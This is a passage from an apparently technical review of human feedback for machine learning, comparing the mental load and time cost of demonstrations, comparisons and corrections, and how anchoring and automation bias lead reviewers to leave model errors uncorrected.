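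Respondents to NASA-TLX rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. This is more informative than a single question, provided that researchers report the six ratings separately. The average can be misleading as a measure of mental effort because it also includes physical demand and how well respondents think they performed.

Response time is the easiest measure to collect, but a slow response can mean hard thinking, slow typing, a long video or a break. Mental load can also change without affecting response time. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), a new labelling tool reduced the load that people reported without noticeably changing how long they took.

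### Showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating

Koppol and colleagues grouped the ways of teaching a system into four archetypes and tested a simple version of each. Half of their participants taught a computer to land a spacecraft in a lunar lander game, and the other half taught it to caption photographs.

| Archetype | Lunar lander | Photo captions |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
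| Categorizing | Give a video of one landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best stretch of one video with a slider | Mark the parts of the photo that best justify the caption |

Showing corresponds to a demonstration and sorting to a preference comparison. The researchers classify both critiques and corrections as evaluating, but the version they tested was a critique.

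The archetypes differ in how much people see, how much they have to return, at how many points they can step in, and how many different responses they could give. For a flight of ten steps with four possible actions at each step, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows two responses, as does a choice between two such flights. Someone who can mark any combination of steps as good has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible responses, and someone who demonstrates the flight has 4¹⁰, or about a million. Koppol and colleagues expected load to rise with the number of possible responses and the size of the response.

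The researchers recruited 150 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 144 after removing partial and duplicate entries, 72 for each task. Each participant answered five questions for each of the four kinds of feedback. The order of the kinds varied between participants so that practice and tiredness wouldn't favour any one of them. While they worked, participants also had to press a key each time a circle turned pink. They rated their confidence after each question, and after each kind of feedback they answered the Paas question and several others about frustration and ease of use.

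| Measure | Lunar lander | Photo captions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort (Paas scale) | Evaluating highest; sorting above categorizing | Evaluating highest |
| Reaction to the pink circle | Slower when showing than when categorizing | Fastest when evaluating |
| Response time | Evaluating longest; sorting longer than showing or categorizing | Evaluating longest |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for showing and categorizing than for sorting and evaluating | Showing highest, then categorizing |
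| Frustration, needless complexity, ease of use | Evaluating worst | Evaluating worst |
| Order of preference | Showing, sorting, categorizing, evaluating | Categorizing, sorting, showing, evaluating |

In both tasks, participants rated evaluating as more mentally demanding than each of the other three kinds of feedback, with p < 0.001 in every comparison (p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference). The paper's overall test statistics for this measure are close to zero, which would mean no difference, but this is probably a misprint.

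Measured by reactions to the pink circle, however, evaluating was the least demanding kind of feedback in the caption task, and showing was more demanding than categorizing in the lander task. Koppol and colleagues note that earlier research had also found that subjective and objective measures of load disagreed. They suggest that people who took longer over a question had more opportunities to attend to the circle. Competition between the tasks may also have contributed. Someone marking parts of a photograph can stop at any moment, but someone flying a lander has to watch it constantly and keep their fingers on the controls, so a slow key press may only mean that their eyes and hands were busy.

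Demonstrations were among the easiest kinds of feedback to give even though they allow the most possible responses, so the expected link between mental load and the number of possible responses didn't hold for them either. The researchers suspect that people take mental shortcuts. For example, a person captioning a photo of a dog types "dog" without considering every word they know.

Nobody in the experiment corrected anything, which limits what we can learn from it about correction. The evaluating task was also rather artificial. Half of the landing videos showed failures, so participants sometimes had to mark the best part of a failed landing. If a caption was wrong, they still had to mark the parts of the photo that best justified it. Correction could be easier, because a person could simply type the right word, or harder, because they would have to work out what the pilot should have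 done. The participants were also not specialists, and five questions are too few to show the fatigue of a full day's annotation.

### Correcting drones and controlling them

Islam and colleagues asked people to make corrections. In their simulator, five drones defend an airport against an intruding drone. A person directs each drone by clicking where it should fly on a map. In the first round, participants controlled all five drones for 30 to 40 episodes. In the second, they watched trained drones for another 30 to 40 episodes and took over when they saw a need. Each round took about 30 to 40 minutes, and participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload survey after each. Thirty people agreed to take part, but only 11 gave demonstrations and completed the survey.

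Those 11 people rated correction as much less mentally demanding than full control. If we pair every rating for full control with every rating for correction, full control has the higher mental demand in about 113 of the 121 pairs. They also reported less time pressure, effort and frustration with correction, and felt they performed better. Physical demand was about the same, as expected, since both tasks consist of clicking on a map.

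The difference is large, but part of it probably comes from the study's design. Everyone controlled the drones first, so they had practised for at least 30 episodes before making any corrections. Most had never handled drones before, and cognitive load theory predicts that load falls as a task becomes familiar. Randomising the order would have made the comparison much more convincing. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for two separate groups, even though the same people did both rounds.

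Both findings can still hold, because the two studies compared different kinds of work. Koppol and colleagues measured the effort of judging which part of an output was best, while Islam and colleagues measured the effort of stepping in when something went wrong. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Typing a single word or flying one lander is fairly simple, so giving feedback on a finished attempt instead saves little effort. Directing five drones means keeping track of all their positions while predicting the path of a sixth, and this kind of interaction between elements fills working memory.

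The mental effort of correction also depends on the quality of the output being corrected. In the drone study, people supervised a system that could already win most episodes by itself, so they could concentrate on the one drone that was going astray. With untrained drones, they would have had to intervene constantly, and the load might have approached that of full control. Even with good drones, supervisors have to stay alert and decide when to interrupt, which a person writing a report from scratch doesn't have to do.

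This suggests that correction reduces mental effort most when producing an answer requires a person to keep track of many things at once and the system already gets most of them right. This inference is based on two very different experiments, neither of which used experts. A radiologist who has written thousands of reports may find a routine one almost automatic, so checking a machine's unfamiliar wording could take more thought than dictating their own.

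### Comparisons against guiding a robot by hand

Robotics researchers often assume that preference comparisons are easy for people, since choosing between two options takes only a click. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested this assumption by comparing this kind of feedback with kinesthetic demonstrations, in which a person guides a robot arm through a movement by hand.

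Their robot had to carry a mug of coffee upright and close to the table while avoiding a laptop and a person. If earlier demonstrations had left it unsure how far to stay from the laptop, it could show two paths that differed mainly in that distance and ask which was better, with a message telling the person what to pay attention to. Twelve people answered such questions about animated paths. For comparison, the researchers used data from an earlier study, in which 12 other people had responded to similar messages by guiding the arm through corrective demonstrations.

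| NASA-TLX rating | Comparisons | Corrective demonstrations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

The comparisons clearly saved physical effort. Physical demand is only one of the six ratings averaged into overall workload, but it accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Without it, little difference remains. The two methods could still differ moderately in mental demand, because groups of 12 are too small to rule that out. The groups also came from separate studies, so differences between the people or settings could have hidden or created an effect.

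The result has little bearing on experts who work at a screen, where corrections aren't physically demanding. It also concerns corrections in which the person supplies a new movement to address a gap in the robot's knowledge, which is closer to giving a second demonstration than to changing "right" to "left" in a report.

### Comparisons against speaking freely

Comparisons can become exhausting when a system needs many of them. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), Shankar, Ding and Gao worked with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, for whom even small movements can be tiring. The participants watched videos of a robot preparing a meal in a kitchen and expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. They did this in three ways, in an order that varied between people:

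- filling in a questionnaire, which took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average;
- comparing pairs of robot settings, which the researchers stopped after 30 minutes;
- saying or typing whatever they thought of the robot's behaviour, which took 6 minutes 16 seconds.

Covering every pair of settings required 153 comparisons, but participants completed only about 41 before the time limit. At that rate, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Free comments, which ranged from 4 to 226 words, scored better than comparisons on all six NASA-TLX scales. A language model translated the comments into rules for the robot.

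This result contrasts a short session with a very long one, so it is weak evidence about the load of a single comparison. A method that chose its questions well would not need to ask about every pair. But the result does show why load per item is a poor guide to the burden of a whole dataset, since an easy choice between two options may become miserable by the fortieth time.

The questionnaire took about two minutes less than free comments, but participants rated it as more mentally and physically demanding. A developer who compared only completion times would have chosen the questionnaire. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for free comments, but this was due to one of the ten participants, who had just finished the comparisons and was still exhausted. Without that person's ratings, both averages were lower for free comments than for the questionnaire.

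Less effort may also mean less information. Shankar and colleagues didn't compare how well the robot behaved after each method, partly because nobody had finished the comparisons. Participants and occupational therapists approved of the rules the system derived from free comments, but we don't know whether they would have preferred rules from the questionnaire.

### Whether a heavier load produces worse labels

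Mental effort matters to a developer mainly if it affects the data. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people perform worse under a heavier workload, so annotators probably do too. But Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, found no work that had directly studied how differences in mental load between kinds of feedback affect what a system learns. More recent studies provide only weak evidence on this question.

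Merker and colleagues found that messages telling people what to focus on reduced their workload and helped the robot learn their preferences. The lighter workload may have led to better answers, but the messages also pointed people to the exact information the robot lacked, which could have improved learning even if the questions had stayed just as tiring. In the same experiment, a better way of choosing questions improved learning without affecting workload, so data can improve even when people don't find feedback easier to give.

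In the drone study, the less demanding method also produced better training data. Drones learned faster from 500 successful episodes with human corrections than from 500 successful episodes under full human control or 500 episodes recorded by a trained drone. The corrected episodes covered a wider range of positions, which Islam and colleagues think explains the advantage. Corrected episodes combine the skill of the person and the trained drone, so there is no way to tell how much, if at all, the lighter mental load contributed.

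*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) studied people reviewing image annotations, some of whom saw visual cues showing where the model was unsure. The researchers measured quality by how much the final annotation overlapped with the correct one, and tested whether the benefit of the cues depended on the load that reviewers reported. They estimated a benefit of 1.05 percentage points for reviewers reporting a low load and 0.28 points for those reporting a high one. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), though it would make sense if overloaded reviewers had no attention to spare for the cues.

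Even a clear correlation between reported load and quality would be hard to interpret, because a careless reviewer may accept every suggestion and truthfully report little effort, while a careful one works hard and catches more errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) starts from a related hypothesis, that people make fewer corrections when each one takes more work. In both cases, a low rating on the Paas scale could mean that errors were left uncorrected.

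Annotation quality is hard to compare across label sets of different sizes. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) found that choosing from a large set of emotion labels was more mentally demanding than choosing from a small one. The researchers warn against comparing annotators' agreement across the sets, because people agree more often when they have fewer options, whatever their mental state.

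Performance is harder to compare when people give different kinds of feedback, because a typed caption, a thumbs-up and a marked region have no common error rate. Koppol and colleagues used response time and confidence as signs of performance, but neither shows whether an answer was right. In a fairer test, the same experts would spend equal time on each method, in random order. Researchers would then train identical models on each method's feedback and compare the models' errors on new cases.

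## When correcting is faster than labelling from scratch

Correcting a machine's proposal spares an expert the work of producing an answer, but adds the work of checking the proposal and fixing its errors. Whether this saves time depends mostly on how good the proposals are.

### The break-even error rate

Let s be the time an expert needs to label an item from scratch, r the time to read and check a proposal, e the number of errors in it, and f the time to fix one error. Correcting is faster when

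r + e · f < s,

so the break-even number of errors is (s − r) / f.

Suppose a radiologist needs six minutes to write a report, three minutes to check a machine's draft against the scan, and 45 seconds to fix each error. Correcting the draft then takes as long as writing the report from scratch when the draft has (360 − 180) / 45 = 4 errors, which is an error rate of 20% if it makes 20 statements. With two errors, correcting takes four and a half minutes, a quarter less than writing from scratch, and with six it takes seven and a half minutes, a quarter more. Even a draft with no errors saves only half the time, because the radiologist still has to check it.

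Checking a draft can take almost as long as writing one if most of the work is understanding the source. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) suggests that people rarely use machine drafts when summarising documents partly because an editor has to read the whole document to check the summary. Doctors checking a note about their own consultation don't have this problem, because they were there.

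Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, give a version of the formula fitted to real timings. The participants corrected part-of-speech tags, which mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The estimated time for a sentence, in seconds, was

3.795 × (number of words) + 5.387 × (number of errors) + 12.57.

Correcting a 20-word sentence with three wrong tags should take about 105 seconds. Only 16 of those seconds are spent fixing the tags, so even a perfect tagger would save little more time on this sentence.

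The formula explains only about 18% of the variation in the timings, so it is more useful for planning a large batch than for predicting how long one sentence will take. It also does not cover tagging from scratch, which Haertel and colleagues assumed was slower. Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012), in *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, found similar variation when eight colleagues corrected the labels on names in news articles. Passages that took one person a long time were not necessarily slow for the others.

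### Two treebank experiments

Some of the most careful comparisons come from treebanks, collections of sentences whose grammatical structure linguists have marked. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus et al., 1993) describes a test from the start of the Penn Treebank project. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts by hand and then corrected four that a program had tagged. Tagging took an average of 44 minutes per 1,000 words and correcting took 20. The corrected texts also had slightly fewer errors.

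All the annotators did the correction task last, after practising on the texts they tagged by hand, and their training had included 15 hours of correcting but only six of tagging. Both gave correction an advantage, though they probably don't account for the whole difference.

The program got about 8% of the tags wrong, which was probably far below the break-even rate, where correcting takes as long as labelling from scratch. Based on the timings, the break-even rate would be about 60% if fixing a tag took as long as assigning one, and about 35% if it took twice as long.

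*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) reports a better-balanced experiment on a harder task. For each word in a Czech text, annotators had to identify the word it depends on and name the relation between them, such as subject or object. The researchers prepared eight texts of 1,250 words. One pair of annotators corrected a parser's proposals for a text while another pair annotated it from scratch. The pairs swapped roles for the next text, and nobody saw the same text twice.

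Annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting on average, with about the same accuracy. But 1.7 appears to be an average of each annotator's ratio, which gives a lot of weight to one very fast corrector, who spent 260 minutes correcting four texts and 630 minutes annotating four others from scratch. Two colleagues saved only 12% and 19% of their time by correcting. The ratio of everyone's total minutes is about 1.4, which is more useful for estimating a project's total hours.

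### Translation

Translators call correcting a machine translation "post-editing". In *DivEMT* (2022), Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues had 18 professionals translate English texts into six languages. For each language, one translator translated a given text from scratch, another corrected a version from Google Translate, and a third corrected one from a weaker open-source system. The translators swapped roles between texts.

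Post-editing was consistently faster than translating from scratch, but the gain varied widely between languages and between the two systems. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the finished translations, so some of the gain could reflect less careful work. They also cite an English–Czech study by Zouhar and colleagues (2021) in which the two methods were about equally fast.

Translation studies often report gains in words per hour, which look larger than the equivalent savings in time. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), post-editing increased output by 172%, which means it cut the time per word by 63%. Individual results ranged from a 7% drop in output to a 410% increase.

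Language also made a large difference in *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a study of banking and finance texts. Post-editing raised output by 60% for translations from German into French but by only 9% for translations into Italian, which cut the time per word by 37% and 8%. The gains might have been larger compared with translation from scratch, because the comparison group had a translation memory, a database that suggests passages from earlier translations.

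### Medical images and texts

Before radiotherapy, specialists outline the organs that the radiation should spare. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, outlining ten organs in the head and neck took 21 minutes by hand. Software outlined them in 20 seconds, and a person then checked and adjusted the outlines, which brought the total to just over nine minutes. Nearly all of that time went to checking and adjusting, so faster software would hardly reduce it.

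Proposals save more time when an item contains many things to label. *An artificial intelligence platform for automated measurement and count estimation* covers ultrasound scans used in fertility treatment, on which experts measure the follicles in each ovary. Measuring by hand took 220 seconds per ovary, and correcting the software's measurements was 2.2 times as fast, including processing time. The savings were greatest for ovaries with many follicles. When the proposals are correct, an expert can often check each extra follicle at a glance instead of measuring it.

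Correction can be faster on average but slower in some cases. In *AI Improves Agreement and Reduces Time for Quantifying Metabolic Tumour Burden*, specialists marked tumours on scans of patients with Hodgkin lymphoma. The median time fell from 7.5 minutes by hand to 4 minutes with software. Of the 32 cases timed with both methods, 23 were faster with the software, two took equally long and seven were slower.

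The time saved also differs between organs. In *Evaluation of segmentation accuracy and the improvement of time effectiveness*, correcting software outlines instead of drawing from scratch reduced the median time for the liver from 28 minutes to 15, and for the right kidney from 8.5 minutes to 3. For the spleen it fell from 9.5 minutes to 5.3, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The middle half of the spleen correction times ranged from under one minute to 12 minutes, so some software outlines took longer to correct than a typical outline takes to draw.

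*Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* reports the largest savings in these studies, with correction cutting the average time for outlining air-filled spaces in the skull by more than 80%. For one of the two structures, the same expert worked on the same ten scans both ways. This removes differences between people, but the expert may have remembered the scans the second time. For the other structure, different experts did the manual and assisted work, so the evidence is much weaker.

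Researchers have found similar savings with clinical text. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 18.5 minutes to rewrite a leaflet about jaw disorders themselves and 5.1 minutes to review a language model's version. The reviewed leaflets were about as accurate as those rewritten by clinicians alone.

*Knowledge graph construction for heart failure using large language models* timed the extraction of medical terms and the relations between them from passages of 500 to 700 words. With a language model's help, the average time per passage fell from 92.6 minutes to 32.1, a saving of 65%. But the slower method included two rounds of human work, about 63 minutes of annotation followed by 31 minutes of expert refinement, and the language model replaced only the first. A project that needed only one round of human labels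 would save about half its time.

Timings are also hard to interpret if one method produces worse labels. *GAIDA* (2026), a study of forms and receipts, avoids this problem by timing each annotation until it matches the correct one. This works only for tasks with a known answer.

### Nine rounds of medieval Latin

In the studies so far, the quality of the proposals stayed the same throughout. A project can also retrain its model on the corrections as they come in, so that later proposals contain fewer errors. Clancy and colleagues trace this method to a 1997 paper by Day and colleagues, who called it "tag-a-little-learn-a-little". It is a form of bootstrapping, since each model helps produce the training data for the next.

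*Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) applies this method to 160 inventories of goods from Marseille, written between 1258 and 1446. The inventories mix Latin with Occitan, the local language, and most of their sentences have no verb. The best existing Latin parser found both the right governing word and the right relation for only 62% of the words.

Each round of the loop had four steps:

1. Pizzorno drew about 200 new sentences at random, with a fixed mix of short and long ones.
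2. The current model proposed an analysis of each sentence.
3. Pizzorno corrected the word classes, grammatical features and dictionary forms, and then the links between words.
4. A new model trained from scratch on all the sentences corrected so far.

The first proposals came from a parser that was trained mainly on the works of Thomas Aquinas and linked 48% of the words correctly. After nine rounds of correction, which covered 1,804 sentences and took 33.2 hours, the figure was 92%.

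| Round | Minutes per sentence | Seconds per token | Tokens with a corrected link | Accuracy of the proposing model on test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 15.9 | 54.3% | 48% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 11.4 | 31.5% | 64% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 9.8 | 23.2% | 62% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 6.9 | 22.2% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 6.9 | 14.1% | 70% |
| 6 | 0.78 | 6.0 | 17.8% | 72% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 15.6% | 81% |
| 8 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 17.8% | 82% |
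| 9 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 18.0% | 92% |

(A token is a word or punctuation mark.)

Time per sentence fell by about 80%, but the drop in corrections can't explain the whole decrease. A straight line through the first and last rounds implies that each percentage-point drop in the correction rate saved 3.4 seconds per sentence. At that rate, a sentence with no errors would take minus 32 seconds to check. The first batch contained more long sentences, which accounts for some of the difference, but the same calculation per token also gives a negative time. Between rounds 5 and 9, the share of corrected tokens rose from 14.1% to 18.0%, yet the time per sentence fell by 41%.

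One possible explanation is that the correction rate covers only the links between words, while the models also improved at word classes, grammatical features and dictionary forms. The model used in round 5 got all of these right for 67% of tokens in the test sentences, and the one used in round 9 for 90%, so Pizzorno probably had fewer of these errors to fix as well. But the largest improvement, between rounds 6 and 7, saved less than two seconds per sentence, and the work sped up by six seconds per sentence between rounds 7 and 8, when these scores hardly changed.

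Practice probably explains much of the rest. The inventories are very repetitive, and ten patterns of word classes account for 44% of their sentences. By the last round, Pizzorno had seen the same constructions hundreds of times.

Pizzorno states that correcting the first parser's output was faster than annotating from scratch, but the study had no from-scratch control, so it doesn't show how much time correction saved. The claim is least certain for the first batch, in which more than half the links needed fixing. Annotation from scratch would also have become faster with practice.

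### Why the loop's gains level off

Retraining removes some errors much more easily than others. The first batch of inventories added many common words to the training data, and the share of dictionary forms in the test sentences that were missing from that data fell from 68% to 36%. Between the fifth and ninth rounds, the share fell only from 15.5% to 13.3%. The remaining words were mostly rare, and correcting a rare word usually doesn't help the model with other words. Of 69 word forms that the first retrained model assigned to the wrong dictionary entry, the last model still got 51 wrong.

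Other errors persist because the text is ambiguous. Pizzorno estimates that a second expert might reasonably have disagreed with the first on about a third of the final model's remaining errors. Clearer guidelines would help more with these than further training. The expert would still have to read even a perfect proposal, so the time per sentence can never fall to zero.

Retraining can also make proposals worse at first. The original parser classified 98% of prepositions correctly, but the first retrained model classified only 11% correctly and the second 4%. Accuracy didn't recover until the sixth model. Because the corrected labels were right, Pizzorno attributes the drop to the small and unusual training sample, which consisted largely of nouns and numbers. A developer who judged the loop by its first few rounds might have abandoned it too early.

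Pizzorno recommends using the correction rate to decide when to stop, since it requires no separate test set. The project's own figures make this look risky. The rate levelled off at around 14–18% from round 5, but the model trained after that round linked only 72% of the test words correctly, compared with 92% for the final model. The correction rate also matched the test results poorly. In round 5, the proposing model got about 30% of the test links wrong, but Pizzorno changed only 14% of the links in the new batch. In round 9, the model got 8% of the test links wrong, but Pizzorno changed 18% of the links in the batch. The batches may have differed from the test sentences in difficulty, or Pizzorno may have left more errors uncorrected in some rounds than in others.

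Corrections may not explain all of the later improvement either. The two largest gains in accuracy came with the sixth and eighth models, for which Pizzorno had also rebuilt the word vectors, the lists of numbers the parser uses to represent words.

### When proposals slow people down

Correcting a machine's wrong label can take longer than labelling from scratch, because the expert has to notice the error, work out what the machine did and undo it. One participant in Clancy and colleagues' study reported that stray mouse clicks could create or alter labels, and that fixing these was harder than annotating from scratch. In Mikulová and colleagues' experiment, two annotators each had one pair of texts on which correcting took longer. One of them spent 180 minutes correcting a text and 155 minutes annotating a similar one from scratch.

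Poor proposals may also save too little time to justify setting up the system. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) tested proposals for FrameNet, a scheme that records which situation a word evokes and which role each phrase plays in it. Annotators changed or added to about 65% of the final annotation sets and created another 17.5% from scratch. The time per sentence fell only slightly. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports a larger saving for ambiguous videos, where the average time fell by 23% with proposals, from 190 seconds to 146.

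Speech transcription is an especially clear case because typing a sentence from scratch is quick. *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces* (2016) compared ordinary correction of automatic transcripts with an interface for retyping them. Average quality was similar, but retyping was better for passages with relatively many errors.

However, a high error rate doesn't always make correction slower. In *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026), annotators outlined regions in industrial images. For one type of image, the proposed regions overlapped poorly with the correct ones: their shared area was only 32% of the total area they covered together. Correcting these proposals still saved most of the annotation time, and the average saving across all image types was 78%. Even a rough start helps because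 drawing such complicated boundaries by hand is slow, which makes s in the formula large enough to outweigh the time spent on many fixes.

A system can also avoid slow corrections by proposing less. When Marcus et al. moved from tagging words to marking sentence structure, they chose a parser that left a phrase unattached if it couldn't determine where the phrase belonged. Annotators could attach loose phrases faster than they could take apart a wrong structure. After six weeks of practice, they corrected about 475 words per hour. Simplifying the parser's output further added another 100 to 200 words per hour but made the treebank less detailed.

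Before committing to either method, developers can estimate the point at which correcting becomes faster for them than labelling from scratch. Pizzorno suggests correcting a trial batch of 200 sentences, which takes a few days at most. Developers could also time the same expert labelling a similar batch from scratch, alternating between the two methods so that practice helps both equally. This would provide the control that the Latin project lacked.

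## Errors that reviewers leave in place

A reviewer can save time by accepting every suggestion unread, so a time saving means little until we know which errors remain. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer accepts, and overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that they reject. Suppose a model labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer with 40% undercorrection and 2% overcorrection leaves 40 of the model's mistakes in place and adds 18 new ones, so 5.8% of the finished labels are wrong.

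The old mistakes do more harm in training than the new ones. If the 18 new ones are random slips, they will be spread across all kinds of scans, and the model will see many more correct labels for similar cases. The 40 old ones cluster where the model already fails. If the model tends to miss small effusions, many small effusions will keep the label "no effusion", and retraining will reinforce the mistake.

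Two psychological effects can cause reviewers to undercorrect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. People who have just seen a number give estimates closer to it, even when the number is irrelevant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. An anchored radiologist examines the scan but stays too close to the suggested answer, while automation bias also covers a radiologist who barely looks at the scan.

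A high rate of undercorrection doesn't prove that either effect occurred. A reviewer who doesn't know the relevant rule might have made the same mistake when labeling from scratch. To tell the difference, researchers need to compare the reviewed labels with labels people give the same items without suggestions.

### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose two radiologists review a model's labels for 100 scans, half of which show an effusion. The model got 20 wrong. Each radiologist catches a random half of these errors and changes nothing else. On average, they both catch five errors, both miss five and disagree about ten. Each ends up with 90 correct labels, and they agree on 90 scans.

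Suppose two other radiologists label the scans from scratch, and each gets a random ten wrong. They agree on only about 82 scans (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If the errors fall evenly on scans with and without an effusion, Cohen's kappa is 0.80 for the first pair and 0.64 for the second. A manager who required a kappa of at least 0.8 would accept the first pair's labels and reject the second's, although both contain the same number of errors.

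The first pair also share about five mistakes, while the second share only one. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the first pair might miss the same ten errors and agree perfectly.

### Two parsers and three answer keys

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured anchoring with 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Five students with a background in linguistics did the work. They had trained for two months and had each annotated about 800 sentences. For every sentence, the researchers randomly gave each student one of five jobs:

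- annotating the sentence from scratch;
- reviewing that annotation;
- reviewing the output of a program called the Turbo parser;
- reviewing the output of a second program, the RBG parser;
- judging the places where the three finished versions differed.

The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced each annotation. Their work gave the researchers three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows how often each parser got both the governing word and the relation right when scored against each key.

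| Answer key | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo output, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG output, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well on the human key, but each beat the other by about four points on the key made from its own output. A developer who built a test set by correcting Turbo's output would wrongly conclude that Turbo was the better parser. Each parser also scored higher on the other's key than on the human one, because the two programs were trained on the same treebank and made some of the same choices.

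The effect on quality was smaller. Where the human and Turbo keys gave different governing words, the judges preferred the human key in 64% of 444 cases. If the judges were always right, the Turbo key contained about 124 more mistakes than the human key, or roughly two per hundred words. Yet Turbo's measured accuracy on governing words was 4.6 points higher when scored against its own key. Some of that gain came from cases where the judges preferred Turbo's analysis or where both analyses may have been defensible.

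The comparison of quality also favoured the human key, because two people had worked on each of its sentences and only one had checked each parser's output. This doesn't explain why each parser did so much better on its own key than on the other parser's, since both of those keys had a single human check.

When the two parsers agreed with each other but not with the human annotation, the judges had little or no preference for the human annotation. When a reviewer had approved an analysis that only one parser proposed, the judges preferred the human annotation in almost 80% of cases. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people should review annotations on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch, but they did not test this procedure.

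### A treebank where quality did not suffer

Mikulová and colleagues found that annotators worked faster when correcting a parser's output, with no loss of quality. Without other aids, the annotators got 95.0% of words right when correcting and 94.5% when starting from scratch.

Their parser was better, which probably explains part of the difference. It had got about 91% of words right in an earlier test on the same kind of text, so it left fewer errors for reviewers to miss. They also compared one person's corrections with one person's annotation from scratch, with no second check of either.

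A true loss of up to a point is still hard to rule out, because each of the two accuracy figures has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. The answer key came from the same experiment. The people who wrote the guidelines compared four annotations of each text, two of them based on the parser's output, and settled the differences. If all four annotators made the same mistake, it stayed in the key.

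This experiment also showed signs of anchoring. Agreement on the relations (kappa) rose from 0.96 to 0.99 when people started from the parser's output, although accuracy hardly changed. Mikulová and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the parser's influence. Annotators in the Penn Treebank test also agreed on more tags when correcting (96.5%) than when tagging from scratch (92.8%). The evidence that suggestions influence people is therefore stronger than the evidence that good suggestions make their work worse.

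### When there is no single right answer

Suggestions can have a larger effect on subjective tasks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) asked crowdworkers to label 200 quotes from conversations in New York about vaccines and community support. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

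A majority vote couldn't remove the influence of the suggestions, because all five people had seen the same ones. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't noticeably change how useful they found them. The label "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. An analyst using the labels made with suggestions would form quite a different picture of why people got vaccinated.

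Some of the suggestions may have pointed out themes the crowdworkers had overlooked, so the higher score may not be purely a mistake. But it isn't independent evidence that GPT-4 was right. People weren't faster with suggestions, though they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

### Ten emissions tables

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a line above it that gave a value for a particular year and category of emissions, "according to the AI". The person had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the values themselves, so they could control where the errors were and what kind.

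They varied three things independently, which produced eight groups:

- whether people who rejected a value also had to type the right one;
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate 10% of people would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them had wrong suggestions and three had right ones.

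People who had to type the right value made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for people who only had to reject the value. A regression controlling for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent showed no effect on accuracy. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject any suggestion, right or wrong.

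The two effects roughly cancelled out because the numbers of right and wrong suggestions were similar. In most annotation projects, the great majority of suggestions are right. If 90% are right, a typing requirement that raises undercorrection by three points and lowers overcorrection by three points would increase the share of correct labels by 2.4 points, but it would also leave more of the model's mistakes in place. Beck and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having one group flag errors and another fix them, so that rejecting a suggestion takes no extra work.

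Neither of the other two changes had a meaningful effect. People who began with three wrong suggestions were no more careful afterwards than people who began with three right ones. The bonus didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small and only one person in ten could win it, or because people were already doing their best.

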